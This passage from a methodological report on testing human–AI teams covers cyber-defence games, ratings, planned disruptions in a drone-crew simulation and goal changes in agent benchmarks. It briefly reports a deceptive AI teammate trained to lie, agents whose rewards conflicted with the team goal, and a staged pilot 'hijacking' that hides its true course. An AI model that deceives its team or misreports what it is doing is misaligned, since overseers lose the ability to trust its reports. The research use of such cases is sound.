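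At a NATO exercise in 2022, by contrast, six human teams had to prevent one another from completing their objectives. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues) tested a prototype AI defender by giving it to three of the teams, chosen at random. The setup is realistic, but the teams' results aren't independent. If the prototype helped its users obstruct their rivals, it would lower the scores of the teams without it, and the gap between the groups would exaggerate how much it improved its users' own work.

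*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. Eighty software and IT workers each defended a simulated cloud network of six nodes for 40 rounds. Each round, the defender protected one node and a learning program attacked one, and the attack succeeded only if they chose different nodes. Half the participants also saw a program's forecasts of where the attack might go. A person reading a forecast is at most a very simple human–AI team, but the study shows how an opponent can complicate a score.

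The outcome measure, the share of data that stayed safe, averaged 0.859 with forecasts and 0.853 without, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.33). Only one node could fall in each round, so all scores were near the top of the scale. If both sides had chosen nodes at random, the average would have been 1 − (1/6 × 5/6), or about 0.861. The study was also too small to detect a modest benefit, and participants picked which version to play.

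The attacker also changed during the session, moving at random about two-thirds of the time in the first ten rounds and 8% of the time in the last ten. The overall average therefore combines results against an easy opponent and a harder one. Automated defenders scored higher than people in rounds 11 to 20 and lower in the other three stages, but the differences were small and Aref and colleagues did not test them statistically.

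The records of individual moves were more informative. After a successful defence, people protected the same node again 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, they did so 13% of the time with forecasts and 8% without, compared with 17% expected from random choice. An attacker that recognised this habit could hit the same node twice.

### Choosing an opponent

When a task includes an opponent, the score measures the team's performance relative to that opponent. Moisan and Gonzalez randomly assigned 927 people to defend against attackers that used different strategies. Each person started with 200 points and played 100 rounds. The adaptive attacker counted the defender's past moves and chose the best reply to them.

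| Attacker | Average final points | Best expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks half the time at random | 156 | 250 |
| Adapts to the defender's past moves | 132 | 395.5 |
| Hacks 2 times in 15 at random | 67 | 66.7 |

The people who faced the theoretically ideal opponent scored lowest, but they had played as well as possible because nothing they did could change their expected result. Such an opponent can therefore be useless for measuring how well people play. Defenders could win the most points against the adaptive attacker, because they could set traps for it once they worked out its rule, but few came close to doing so.

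A similar problem arises in the Interactive Defense Game. In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) had 120 people each defend a small company network against one of two scripted attackers. "Beeline" goes straight for the most important server, and "Meander" wanders through the network. Both groups lost about 35% of the maximum, which is the 160 points a game that someone who did nothing would have lost to Beeline, or the 100 they would have lost to Meander. The raw averages of 56 points lost to Beeline and 35 to Meander make the Beeline group look worse.

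Over seven games, people improved significantly against Beeline but not against Meander. Prebot and colleagues think Beeline's direct route was easier to predict, though they note it also left more room for improvement. If people learned the route, their later scores partly measure knowledge of one script. AI members can also learn a script. In *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), one AI defender learned to use many decoys of a single kind against a Beeline attacker and a wider range of decoys against Meander.

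The main options trade off as follows.

| Opponent | Repeatability | Realism | Risk of learning the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| One script | High, since every team faces the same rules | Low, unless real opponents are just as rigid | High |
| Fixed pool of programs | High, if every team faces the same mix | Depends on how varied the pool is | Lower, but teams can learn the pool over many games |
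| People | Low, since people differ, tire and improve | High, if they have the right expertise | No script, but regular opponents have habits |

A program that learns during the session, like the attacker in Aref and colleagues' game, is less repeatable than one might expect of software, because each participant's moves shape the opponent they later face. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* describes an experiment that compared such opponents with simpler ones. People played attackers against computer defenders that used a fixed strategy, an optimally randomized one, or a continually updated model of the individual player.

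For most testbeds, a fixed pool of opponents is probably the best default. Teams can practise against some of them and face the others in the final test. If a team's score drops sharply against the new opponents, and those opponents are no harder for other teams, the team had probably learned the scripts of the opponents it practised against. A smaller set of games against people can then show whether the results hold outside the pool. Switching opponents halfway through a game is a different test, closer to the planned disruptions in other testbeds.

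### Ratings

When teams play different opponents, researchers often turn wins and losses into ratings. The best-known method is the Elo system, which comes from chess:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_team)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two teams with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If a team wins 60% of its games against an opponent and draws none, it leads by 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 rating points. If the capture-the-flag games had no draws, the strong humans' 21% win rate would put them about 230 points behind the slowed agents.

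After each game, the system adds K × (actual score − expected score) to the team's rating, where K sets how fast ratings change. With K = 32, a team rated 70 points above its opponent gains about 13 points for a win and loses about 19 for a defeat. If it wins 60% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out.

Estimating a rating takes many games. A team that wins 60 out of 100 could plausibly have a true win rate anywhere from 50% to 70%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 0 to nearly 150 points. People may also improve a good deal over 100 games, so the team's true rating could change while it is being estimated.

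Elo also assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. But C's tactics may work well against A's, so that C beats A 60% of the time. If all three play each other equally often, they end up with equal ratings, and the formula wrongly predicts that each player has a 50% chance of winning every game. A rating should therefore be reported with a description of the pool and, ideally, the results for each pairing.

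A rating of the whole team also doesn't show how much each member contributed, just as the scores of 80 in the earlier example didn't. Even if we assume that a team's rating of 1,600 is the sum of the person's and the AI system's contributions, any two numbers that add up to 1,600 will fit, no matter how many games the pair plays. Researchers have to change the partners, as in the Team Space Fortress squads, to start separating the contributions.

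### Do opponents change conclusions about teamwork?

There is good evidence that opponents change scores, but very little on whether they change which human–AI team scores highest. To find out, researchers would need to test the same people with at least two AI partners, either with and without an opponent or against different opponents, and see whether the ranking of the partners changed.

The studies above each cover part of that design. Li and colleagues varied the partner but kept the same fortress. Prebot and colleagues varied the attacker, but their participants defended alone. *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) examined adaptation to different types of both teammates and opponents. It used a game in which three guards defend a fort against three attackers, but all the players were programs. Aref and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment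 by Du and colleagues in which people and AI agents defended a network together.

Adding an opponent could plausibly change how teams rank. In the Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, people preferred the rule-based partner and understood it better. An opponent might also find such a partner easier to understand, so a team that coordinates through fixed habits could do well in a cooperative game but badly in a contest.

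### Competing interests inside the team

Members can also have conflicting interests without any outside opponent, for example when an employer pays them partly for their own results. Suppose that helping a teammate costs the helper 2 points and gains the teammate 6. The two-person team gains 4 points in total, or 2 per member. If a share w of the helper's pay depends on their own points and the rest on the team's average, helping changes their pay by

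2(1 − w) − 2w = 2 − 4w

The helper gains from helping if w is below one half and loses if it is above. Refusing to help is therefore a mistake in the first case and a sensible response to the pay scheme in the second, though the two refusals might look the same in a log. Better communication could correct the mistake but wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

Training can give an AI member a conflict like this. None of the 13 bait agents in Team Space Fortress received a reward for destroying fortresses. Most were rewarded for staying alive in the danger zone, which usually helps the shooter. Two were instead rewarded for their distance from the fortress and the direction they faced, and penalised for dying. Those two had the lowest averages of any bait in the published table of pairings, at 3.7 and 3.5 kills a minute, while the rest averaged between 5.0 and 5.9. Their training rewards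 are a likely reason, although the agents also differed in other ways.

In the extreme case, a member works against the team. Aref and colleagues cite work by Musaffar and colleagues (2025) in which an AI teammate trained to lie lowered the team's score over successive rounds. Such a group no longer meets the definition of a team, because its members don't share a goal. Hughes and Habli use a classification that similarly separates negotiation, in which parties in conflict seek an agreement, from joint problem-solving. Designers can build a testbed to study either, but they need to report how they paid the people and what they trained the AI system to maximise.

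## Changing goals and unexpected events

A task can also change without an opponent, as when a road floods, a tool breaks, or a client changes their request. Experimenters stage such events, called perturbations, to see how a team adapts. Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams*, reviewed 110 articles and noted that experimenters can briefly disturb most features of a task, a team or an AI system, often using few resources.

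### Three kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | A flood blocks the planned route | Whether the member who notices tells the others, and whether they find another way to the same goal |
| The team's means | A screen goes blank, or the AI system stops understanding messages | Whether members know enough about each other's work to cover for one another |
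| The goal | The client halves the budget or withdraws a request | Whether the team can drop work it was doing well and keep what is still useful |

In a task that never changes, team members can score well by repeating a routine. For example, an AI cook in *Overcooked-AI* might put an onion on the counter every eight seconds, and a human cook might learn to collect one every eight seconds. The handovers go smoothly even though neither cook needs to pay attention to the other, so an AI cook that watches its partner earns the same score as one that follows a routine. If the human's pot then breaks, the AI cook that watches its partner will stop sending onions, while the one that follows a routine will keep putting them on the counter.

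### The drone crew with a synthetic pilot

Much of the evidence on planned disruptions comes from the simulated drone task described earlier. In each 40-minute mission, a crew of three tries to photograph 11 or 12 targets. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot the speed and altitude limits at the next target. The pilot flies the aircraft and agrees on a speed and altitude with the photographer, whose camera settings depend on them. The photographer then tells the other two whether the picture is good. The crew communicates only by text chat, and one late message can delay everyone.

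*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an experiment in which a computer program took over as pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory had built the program as a model of human thinking, with about 2,400 rules. It could read and write chat messages but couldn't process all the ways people phrase things, so its teammates received a template for writing to it.

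The researchers compared three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each kind flying five missions. In synthetic crews, the pilot was the program. In control crews, the pilot was a novice, like the other two members. In experimenter crews, the pilot was a researcher who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment.

| Average | Synthetic crews | Control crews | Experimenter crews |
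|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The team score starts at 1,000 and falls with, for example, missed targets and time spent in a warning state. The efficiency score also starts at 1,000 and falls by one point for each second the aircraft spends close to a target and by 200 for a missed photo.

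McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that synthetic crews did as well as control crews over whole missions but handled individual targets less efficiently. The claim about whole missions is less secure. The difference in team scores was not significant (p = 0.178), but with ten crews of each kind, that doesn't show the crews were equally good. In addition, the synthetic teammate stopped responding to the rest of its crew in four missions. The researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates, which removes some of the worst failures from the comparison.

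The program had more trouble working with people than flying. In 120 test runs with simple programs as partners, it had averaged 889 on the pilot's own score, well above the novices, but with human partners it averaged 608.

The synthetic pilot asked for the information it needed but didn't anticipate what its teammates needed. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, suggest that the pilot's human teammates volunteered less information, as mentioned earlier, because of entrainment, in which one member's communication habits spread to the others.

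The message counts fit that account but don't prove it. Synthetic crews sent the fewest status updates, but the averages cover the whole crew, so some of the gap may come from the pilot's own silence. Cooke and colleagues point out that control crews cut their questions about each other's status from 14.2 a mission to 7.4 over the five missions, while synthetic crews showed no similar drop. But synthetic crews asked only 5.5 to begin with, so they had few to cut. The template may also have discouraged people from sending the pilot anything extra.

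Beliefs about machines might also explain part of the difference. In an earlier experiment with 20 crews, every pilot was human, but researchers told half the crews that theirs was a program. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, report that those crews planned less and were less efficient at targets, even though they liked their pilot more. Some may not have believed what they were told. When asked afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers in those crews said they had suspected that the pilot was a person, although the wording of the question may have prompted that answer.

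Crews in the main experiment also met occasional "roadblocks", such as a new target that appeared during the mission. Experimenter crews' odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times those of control crews and seven times those of synthetic crews. But a roadblock appeared only when the aircraft reached a certain position, and experimenter crews triggered more of them than the others did, so the three groups didn't face quite the same test.

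### Failures on a schedule

A real AI pilot doesn't fail on cue, so in later experiments a hidden researcher imitated the program, including its limited English. This is known as the Wizard of Oz method. It let the researchers plan failures like these:

| Failure | What happens | How the crew can overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | The photographer's or pilot's screen stops showing flight information | A teammate sends the missing figures |
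| One-way cut | The photographer's messages no longer reach the pilot | The navigator relays them |
| Power failure | All six screens go dark one by one, then return | Members exchange the camera and flight settings early |
| Misunderstanding | The pilot applies the wrong speed and altitude | Teammates repeat the right figures until the pilot uses them |
| Hijacking | After a cyberattack, the pilot flies to an enemy location while claiming to be on course | A teammate alerts an intelligence officer and the crew returns to its course |

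The crew also had to get a good photo of the target within five and a half to ten minutes, depending on the failure.

In one of these experiments, crews flew ten missions over two sessions. Demir and colleagues report that the crews got better at overcoming equipment failures but worse at overcoming pilot failures, and did poorly against the hijacking. Johnson and colleagues compared the three best and three worst crews from an earlier experiment in the series to find out why their performance differed. Equipment failures required members to pass information between workstations quickly. Pilot failures required persistence, because people had to keep correcting the pilot when they might have preferred to give up on it.

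Johnson and colleagues then tested two kinds of training on 30 new crews. In coordination training, the pilot set an example during one practice mission by sending or requesting key information after 20 seconds instead of 60. In calibration training, the researchers warned people that the pilot was unfinished and made mistakes. The researchers expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with failures of the pilot.

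Calibration training kept people's trust in the pilot higher but didn't improve their results. Coordination training made no difference to how many equipment failures crews overcame, but crews who received it overcame more failures of the pilot than untrained crews did (p = 0.024). They also volunteered more information for each request they made, and this lasted through five further missions in which the pilot no longer set the example. Because the researchers assigned crews to training at random, this is better evidence of entrainment than the original experiment provides. However, these crews had also seen slides encouraging them to share information, which could also explain the result.

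### Measuring the response to a disruption

Gorman, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system*, developed a way to compare a team and its equipment before, during and after a perturbation. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, applied it to the planned failures. The method has four steps:

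1. Every second, the software records 39 signals in three layers: communication (who sends a message to whom), controls (which settings people change) and vehicle (speed, altitude and so on).
2. It treats each distinct combination of signals as one state of the system.
3. Over a moving window of 120 seconds, it calculates how varied the states are, using H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the window spent in state i.
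4. The researchers look for the times after the failure begins when H first becomes unusually high or low, when it is most extreme, and when it is last unusual.

If the system stays in one state for the whole window, H is 0. If it spends 30 seconds in each of four states, H is 2.

In both experiments that Grimm and colleagues analysed, H was higher during failures than during routine flying, but it rose no more in high-scoring crews than in low-scoring ones. H rises when people and equipment behave in more varied ways, which could happen because the crew is working around the problem or because it is panicking.

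Timing may be more informative. When the pilot failed in the first experiment, crews whose vehicle layer settled sooner were somewhat more efficient at the target (r about −0.33). However, the researchers calculated 192 correlations for that experiment, and about ten would reach the usual significance threshold by chance. They also defined "unusual" relative to the values during the failure itself so that they could time every failure, which means that even a crew that ignored the failure would receive a recovery time. The National Academies committee called Gorman and colleagues' method promising but wanted more research to validate it.

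Grimm and colleagues also scored resilience as the efficiency at the next target minus the efficiency at the target with the failure. In one example, efficiency rose from 622 during the failure to 935 afterwards, a score of 313. In another, it rose from 938 to 974, a score of only 36, although the failure had hardly affected that crew. A crew that did badly at both targets would also get a low score, so Grimm and colleagues recommend looking at both efficiencies as well as the difference.

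Most testbeds can start with two simpler measures. Let b be the team's average output per period before the disruption, and Pₜ its output in period t afterwards. The recovery time is how long the team takes to get back to at least 95% of b and stay there for two periods. The share of performance lost in the meantime is

Σ (b − Pₜ) / (b × n)

where the sum runs over the n periods before recovery.

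Suppose that two teams each process 20 orders every ten minutes until their scheduling tool fails.

| Minutes after the failure | Orders, Team C | Orders, Team D |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 8 | 0 |
| 10–20 | 12 | 20 |
| 20–30 | 16 | 20 |
| 30–40 | 20 | 20 |
| 40–50 | 20 | 20 |

Team C carries on by hand and takes 30 minutes to recover. It loses 12 + 8 + 4 = 24 of the 60 orders it would normally have processed, or 40%. Team D stops work to set up a replacement tool. It recovers in 10 minutes but loses all 20 orders in that time, or 100%. The percentages make Team D look much worse, although it lost fewer orders. Measuring both teams over the same 50 minutes avoids this problem, because each would normally process 100 orders in that time. Team C then loses 24% and Team D 20%.

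Some teams never recover from a disruption, and researchers need to report how many, because leaving them out would make the average recovery time look too short. It also helps to have other teams do the same task without the disruption, because people usually improve with practice, and a disrupted team's earlier output may be lower than what it would otherwise have achieved by then.

### Users who change their minds

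The planned failures in the drone task all affect how the crew can reach its goal, but the goal itself, a good photo of every target, stays the same. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how language-model agents respond when a customer's goal changes. It has 315 customer-service tasks for a bank, an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer and works through a list of goals hidden from the agent, such as proving their identity, reviewing recent transactions and then disputing one. The customer moves to the next goal after, for example, four messages about the same one, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

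After a customer changes goals, Rana and colleagues count the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it first uses a relevant tool and until it achieves the goal. If the customer changes goals at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the three recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. The benchmark's recovery rate counts a change as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if the agent then fails to achieve it.

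These are the results for the airline tasks that the researchers wrote themselves. Task success includes partial credit.

| Model | Changes recovered | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o had the highest recovery rate, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more of the work successfully. Today's models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date. But the two measures ranked the models differently, which is still a reason to record both whether the team notices the change and whether it achieves the new goal.

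The benchmark used simulated customers, so it can't show how real people announce a change or how patient they are with an agent that misses it. In the published examples, the customer makes a new request without withdrawing an earlier one, so the agent has little to undo. Because the agent's behaviour can trigger the change, different agents may face it at different points, as the drone crews did with roadblocks.

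### Scripting a change of goal

Suppose a person and an AI system have an hour to plan a conference for 200 people, and halfway through the client decides to hold it online. The change makes their work on hotels and catering useless, though they can still use the list of speakers. For this to be a fair test, the designer has to decide several things in advance.

If both members receive the message about the change, the task mainly tests replanning. If only the person receives it, the task also tests whether they pass it on and whether the AI system asks why its partner has stopped looking at hotels. Every team should get the same arrangement. The software should also log when each member opened the message, because an AI system may process it immediately while a person may be busy with something else.

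The designer can schedule the change by the clock or by the team's progress. If the change comes at minute 30, every team has the same time left, but faster teams have more finished work to lose. Triggering it after the fifth completed item means every team is at the same stage, but slower teams have less time left and some may never complete five items. Scheduling by the clock is usually better, provided that the designer logs how much each team had done when the change came.

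When the goal changes, the team needs to know whether its old work still has value so that it can decide what to keep. If the client will still pay for the hotel research, for example, finishing it may be reasonable. The message announcing the change is a good place to explain this, because a rule in the opening instructions would reveal that a change is coming. If the client withdraws a request completely, the team should stop working on it, and the researchers can measure how much work the team still does on it.

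**Which goal the final score uses.** The final score should normally use the goal in force at the end, with credit for earlier work only if the team knew that it would still count. Suppose one team ignores the client's message changing the goal and ends with a plan worth 90 points under the original goal and 40 under the new one. Another team switches immediately and ends with a plan worth 50 and 80. The team that ignored the client wins by 40 points under the original goal and loses by 40 under the new one. Both teams average 65 across the two goals, so using the average would not reward the team that switched.

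Two people on a team may want different things. For instance, one may ask the AI system to cut costs while the other asks for a better video platform. The script should specify whose instruction takes priority, or that the AI system should ask them to agree. Otherwise graders can't tell whether the AI system was right to follow one of them.

Two comparison groups make the result easier to interpret. One group plans the online conference from the start and has the full hour. Its score shows roughly what a team could achieve if the client never changed the goal. The other group does the same task in 30 minutes. If the teams whose goal changed do worse than this second group, their earlier work hindered them, perhaps because they tried to reuse too much of it.

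### Surprise and repeatability

A team can be surprised by the same event only once, but one event per team gives researchers very little data. If five of ten teams overcome a surprise, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. With 15 successes in 30 teams, the range is still about 30% to 70%. Giving each of ten teams ten disruptions would produce 100 results, but the later disruptions would be less surprising, and results from the same team aren't independent.

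In the ten-mission drone experiment, each crew faced the hijacking only once, at the end of the last mission, so Grimm and colleagues left it out of their statistical tests. The other failures occurred twice in every mission after the first, 18 in all, and each kind recurred at least once. The crews' improvement at dealing with failed equipment may mean that they became more adaptable, or only that they learned how to handle those particular failures. Disruptions meant to test a team can also change it. Johnson and colleagues mention earlier research in which deliberate disruptions during training prepared all-human teams for new conditions.

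Researchers can reduce the problem by planning several events that look different but need the same kind of response. For example, a broken chat link and a member who is called away both require someone to pass on messages by another route. Some sessions should have no disruption, so that teams can't count on one. The order of events should also vary between teams. All of Johnson and colleagues' crews met the failures in the same order, with more complex ones later, so a fall in success over the missions could come from harder failures or from tiredness.

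Researchers should report a team's response to its first disruption separately, because it is the only one the team has had no practice with. An AI system that keeps no memory between sessions can face the same event as if it were new each time, unless its developers have trained it on the test. Its human partners will remember the event, so each additional surprise of the same kind requires new people. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, each crew required about seven hours with two new participants.

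## How realistic the task and the participants need to be

Sessions as long as those in the drone experiments are worth running only if a simpler task or easier-to-find participants would have led to a different conclusion.

### Physical and psychological fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a testbed matches the work it represents. A testbed has physical fidelity if it looks, sounds and handles like the real setting, and psychological fidelity if it requires the same kind of thinking, such as dividing attention or deciding with more information than anyone has time to read. An exact replica of a control room has little psychological fidelity if nothing ever goes wrong in it. A cooking game in which orders arrive too fast may pressure two people to set priorities much as a busy emergency ward does.

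In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, Sonalysts suggests that psychological fidelity alone is more likely to be acceptable in exploratory research, while a study of one specific use may need more physical fidelity. For example, a text chat about a fictional mission is enough to study whether people volunteer less information to an AI partner that never volunteers any, provided that the team members need each other's information. But to study whether a pilot will notice an AI system's warning, researchers need to copy the warning's size, sound and position on the screen, because these are part of what they are testing.

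It is hard to guess which details of a task matter. Singh (2025), in *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, compared several ways of combining people and AI in a task set on a map with improvised bombs. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of bombs the same greatly changed how well some arrangements did relative to others, even though the change had seemed harmless. Researchers who use only one map, however realistic, could therefore recommend an arrangement that works best only on maps of that size.

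### What military experts and researchers asked for

Sonalysts wanted a testbed that resembled joint command and control, in which commanders make fast decisions using data from every branch of the armed forces. It invited 13 of its own employees with military backgrounds to take a survey, and 12 completed it. They accepted tasks that were only analogous to military ones, as long as teams had to process a lot of incoming data and make complex decisions. They also wanted the testbed to support several linked teams that could talk, write and meet face to face. But five respondents said they didn't know how teams in the new command system would be organised, so the survey is weak evidence of what that work will demand.

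Sonalysts invited 19 researchers from universities and government laboratories to take a survey. Eleven took part, and eight of them finished. Respondents pointed to existing testbeds and asked for automatic transcription and coding of what team members say to each other, which is slow to do by hand.

Sonalysts combined the researchers' suggestions with the features it had asked them to rate, which gave 289 entries. It sorted these into more than 100 categories, dropped categories with fewer than three entries and merged similar ones, leaving 23 features. It then grouped the features under eight criteria and weighted each criterion using the two surveys and its own priorities.

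| Criterion | Weight | What earns a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 3 | Records results and processes, for individuals and for the team |
| Implementation | 3 | Cheap and quick to set up |
| Teaming | 2 | Four to 12 members, with people or agents in any role |
| Task features | 2 | Realistic information demands and adjustable difficulty |
| Scenario writing | 2 | Easy to create scenarios that fit a research question |
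| Data processing | 1 | Easy to export and chart the data |
| Architecture | 1 | Open source and easy to modify |
| Agents | 1 | Easy to plug in different AI systems |

The firm considered about 20 testbeds and games and scored 11 of them. Two raters gave each one up to 10 points per criterion, so the highest possible weighted total was 150. These were the five finalists:

| Testbed | Task | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
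|---|---|---|---|
| ASIST Dragon | Bomb disposal in *Minecraft* | 101 | 101 |
| *Neverwinter Nights* | Fantasy role-playing game, adaptable to other settings | 94 | 106 |
| ASIST Saturn+ | Rescue missions in *Minecraft* | 87 | 95 |
| *Blocks World for Teams* | Finding and delivering coloured blocks | 85 | 78 |
| *Black Horizon* | Manoeuvring satellites | 75 | 85 |

*Overcooked-AI* received 59 from both raters, partly because it has only two players.

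The order of the top five could easily have been different. The weighting formula had given implementation a weight of 1, but Sonalysts raised it to 3 because cost mattered to the firm and the surveys had hardly covered it. With a weight of 1, *Neverwinter Nights* would have averaged 88 out of 130 and ASIST Dragon 86, although the same five would still have led. The raters also worked mainly from published descriptions, and ASIST Dragon had not yet launched.

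When scores are added up, a testbed can rank highly even if it lacks something the research needs. Players in *Black Horizon* compete individually, and the raters gave it only 1 and 2 out of 10 for teaming, but its other scores were high enough to put it in the final five. Sonalysts then dropped it because of the lack of teaming. A researcher who needs interdependence should probably rule out testbeds that lack it before scoring the rest.

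Sonalysts sorts testbeds by interdependence, relevance (how directly the task transfers to the real setting) and the sophistication of the agents they can accommodate. Basic research on what makes people trust an AI teammate may need high interdependence and sophisticated agents but only moderate relevance. A test of a particular product for a particular job may need all three to be high. Sonalysts found established scales only for interdependence, so researchers have to judge the other two themselves.

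### Time, practice and secrecy

Rich tasks take a long time to learn. Until players are competent, Sonalysts warns, their mistakes can add so much noise that they hide the effect of whatever the experimenter changed. Long missions also mean fewer teams. For an experiment that compares two AI partners, the smallest difference that researchers can reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of team scores and n is the number of teams with each partner. "Reliably" here means an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold.

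Suppose a laboratory has 120 hours for sessions and wants to compare two partners. With a one-hour task, it can test 60 teams with each partner and detect a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations. With a six-hour task, it can test only 10 teams with each partner and detect a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations. The extra practice would have to reduce the spread of scores by about 60% for the long task to be equally sensitive. The long task may still be the better choice if the effect takes hours to appear, as a gradual loss of trust might.

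Researchers can also give participants a short practice session and let them begin the task only after they pass a test. This reduces the noise from beginners, but it removes slow learners from the sample, who may most need a good AI partner.

Military scenarios bring further problems. *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (Wong, Bennett and colleagues) describes plans to test two US Navy prototypes. One responds to speech and gestures in a command room, and the other helps plan missions for uncrewed vehicles. An unrealistic scenario can be too easy to solve. But planning a mission at its real pace would take weeks, and using real areas of operation can make the scenario classified.

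Wong and colleagues therefore propose three versions of the scenario. The public version is a disaster-relief mission, the restricted version is the defence of a base with hypothetical Navy resources, and the classified version uses exercises from the Navy's own schools. They also plan to run three groups of participants almost in parallel. College students would try out many ideas quickly, and Navy civilians and active-duty sailors would then check the promising ones.

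If only students do the disaster-relief version and only sailors do the classified one, a difference between their results could come from either the people or the scenario. Having some sailors also do the disaster-relief version would help separate these effects.

### Who plays the AI system

Researchers can put a hidden human operator, a scripted agent or a live language model in the AI's place.

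| Who plays the AI | What researchers control | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden operator | The AI's apparent abilities and the timing of its failures | Evidence about any real system, and some consistency, because operators differ and tire |
| Scripted agent | Almost everything, since the same situation brings the same response | The ability to handle requests that the programmer didn't foresee |
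| Live language model | The model version, its instructions and its tools | Exact repetition and control over when mistakes happen |

A hidden operator, as in the later drone experiments, lets researchers study how people respond to an AI system that doesn't exist yet. It also lets them use software that can't connect to an agent. Sonalysts cites a testbed built on the commercial game *Overcooked! 2*, in which researchers imitated the AI system for this reason. But the operator may understand a vague message that a real system would misread, which would make communication look easier than it is. Operators therefore need strict rules about what they may understand, what they may say and how quickly they may reply.

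A scripted agent avoids differences between operators, but it suits narrow tasks best. Even with the drone crews' elaborate synthetic pilot, teammates had to follow a template. A live language model can discuss a holiday or a spreadsheet without restricting how its partner words things, so it is the most realistic choice for open-ended work.

The main practical risk with a live model is that its provider may replace it during a study. Suppose researchers test 20 teams with one set of instructions for the model, then 20 teams with another. If the provider installs a better model between the two groups and it adds 5 points to every score, the second set of instructions will seem to add 5 points even if it has no effect. If the researchers instead assign the instructions at random throughout the study, the change will affect both groups about equally. The comparison will then be fair, although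 the average scores will reflect a mixture of two models.

Researchers can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version, as Shao and colleagues did with GPT-4o and other commercial models in Collaborative Gym. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, though, so other laboratories may be unable to repeat the experiment later. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy. In either case, they should log the version used in every session and regularly send the model a fixed set of test messages to detect unannounced changes.

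### Who plays the person

| Who plays the person | What researchers gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Many participants of similar age and education, often under supervision | Professional knowledge and habits |
| Online workers | Large samples quickly, often from a wider range of backgrounds | Control over attention, equipment and interruptions |
| Professionals | The knowledge and habits of the real job | Numbers, because experts are scarce and busy |
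| Simulated people | Many repeat sessions with fixed profiles and knowledge | Evidence of how real people tire, get confused or lose patience |

Online studies can lose a lot of data. In the Team Space Fortress experiments, only about half of the people recruited online produced valid sessions. Losses like these can also bias comparisons between AI partners. If a frustrating partner makes more people give up, the teams that remain will be unusually patient, and the partner will look better than it is. Researchers should report how many people dropped out with each partner.

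People also differ in how well they work with AI, and Kulveit and colleagues consider this a particularly important source of confusion in team tests. A student may know less than a sailor about naval planning but more about getting useful answers from a chatbot. If the student's team does better, the reason could be the AI system, the task's low demand for naval knowledge or the student's experience with chatbots. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure this skill. Researchers could give participants a short exercise before the main task, using a different AI system so that they don't get extra practice with the one being tested.

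### Collaborative Gym with simulated and real users

Shao and colleagues designed Collaborative Gym so that either a simulated or a real person can work with an AI agent on the same kinds of open-ended task. The person has something to contribute in each of the three tasks. In travel planning, they have their own preferences. In writing the "related work" section of a research paper, which describes earlier studies, they often know the field. In data analysis, they may understand the subject, while the agent is good at writing code.

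Some parts of the workspace are private, such as the agent's search results. The software announces changes to the shared parts and alerts both partners when nothing has happened for a while. The simplest collaborative agent can work on the task, send a message or wait. Another version adds a planning step, in which the model first chooses among these three options.

For the simulated sessions, the researchers prepared 102 travel requests, 100 papers and 110 data questions. GPT-4o played the user and received hidden information, such as the traveller's preferences. The search tools used stored databases so that every agent would get the same results, and each session ended after at most 30 steps. For the real sessions, 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need used a website with live tools such as Google Maps. They completed 150 sessions, 50 for each task.

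All the real users worked with the GPT-4o agent that had the planning step, so that agent's results with simulated and real people can be compared directly.

| Measure | Travel planning | Related work | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work delivered, simulated users | 73.5% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| Work delivered, real users | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Initiative entropy, simulated users | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
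| Initiative entropy, real users | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
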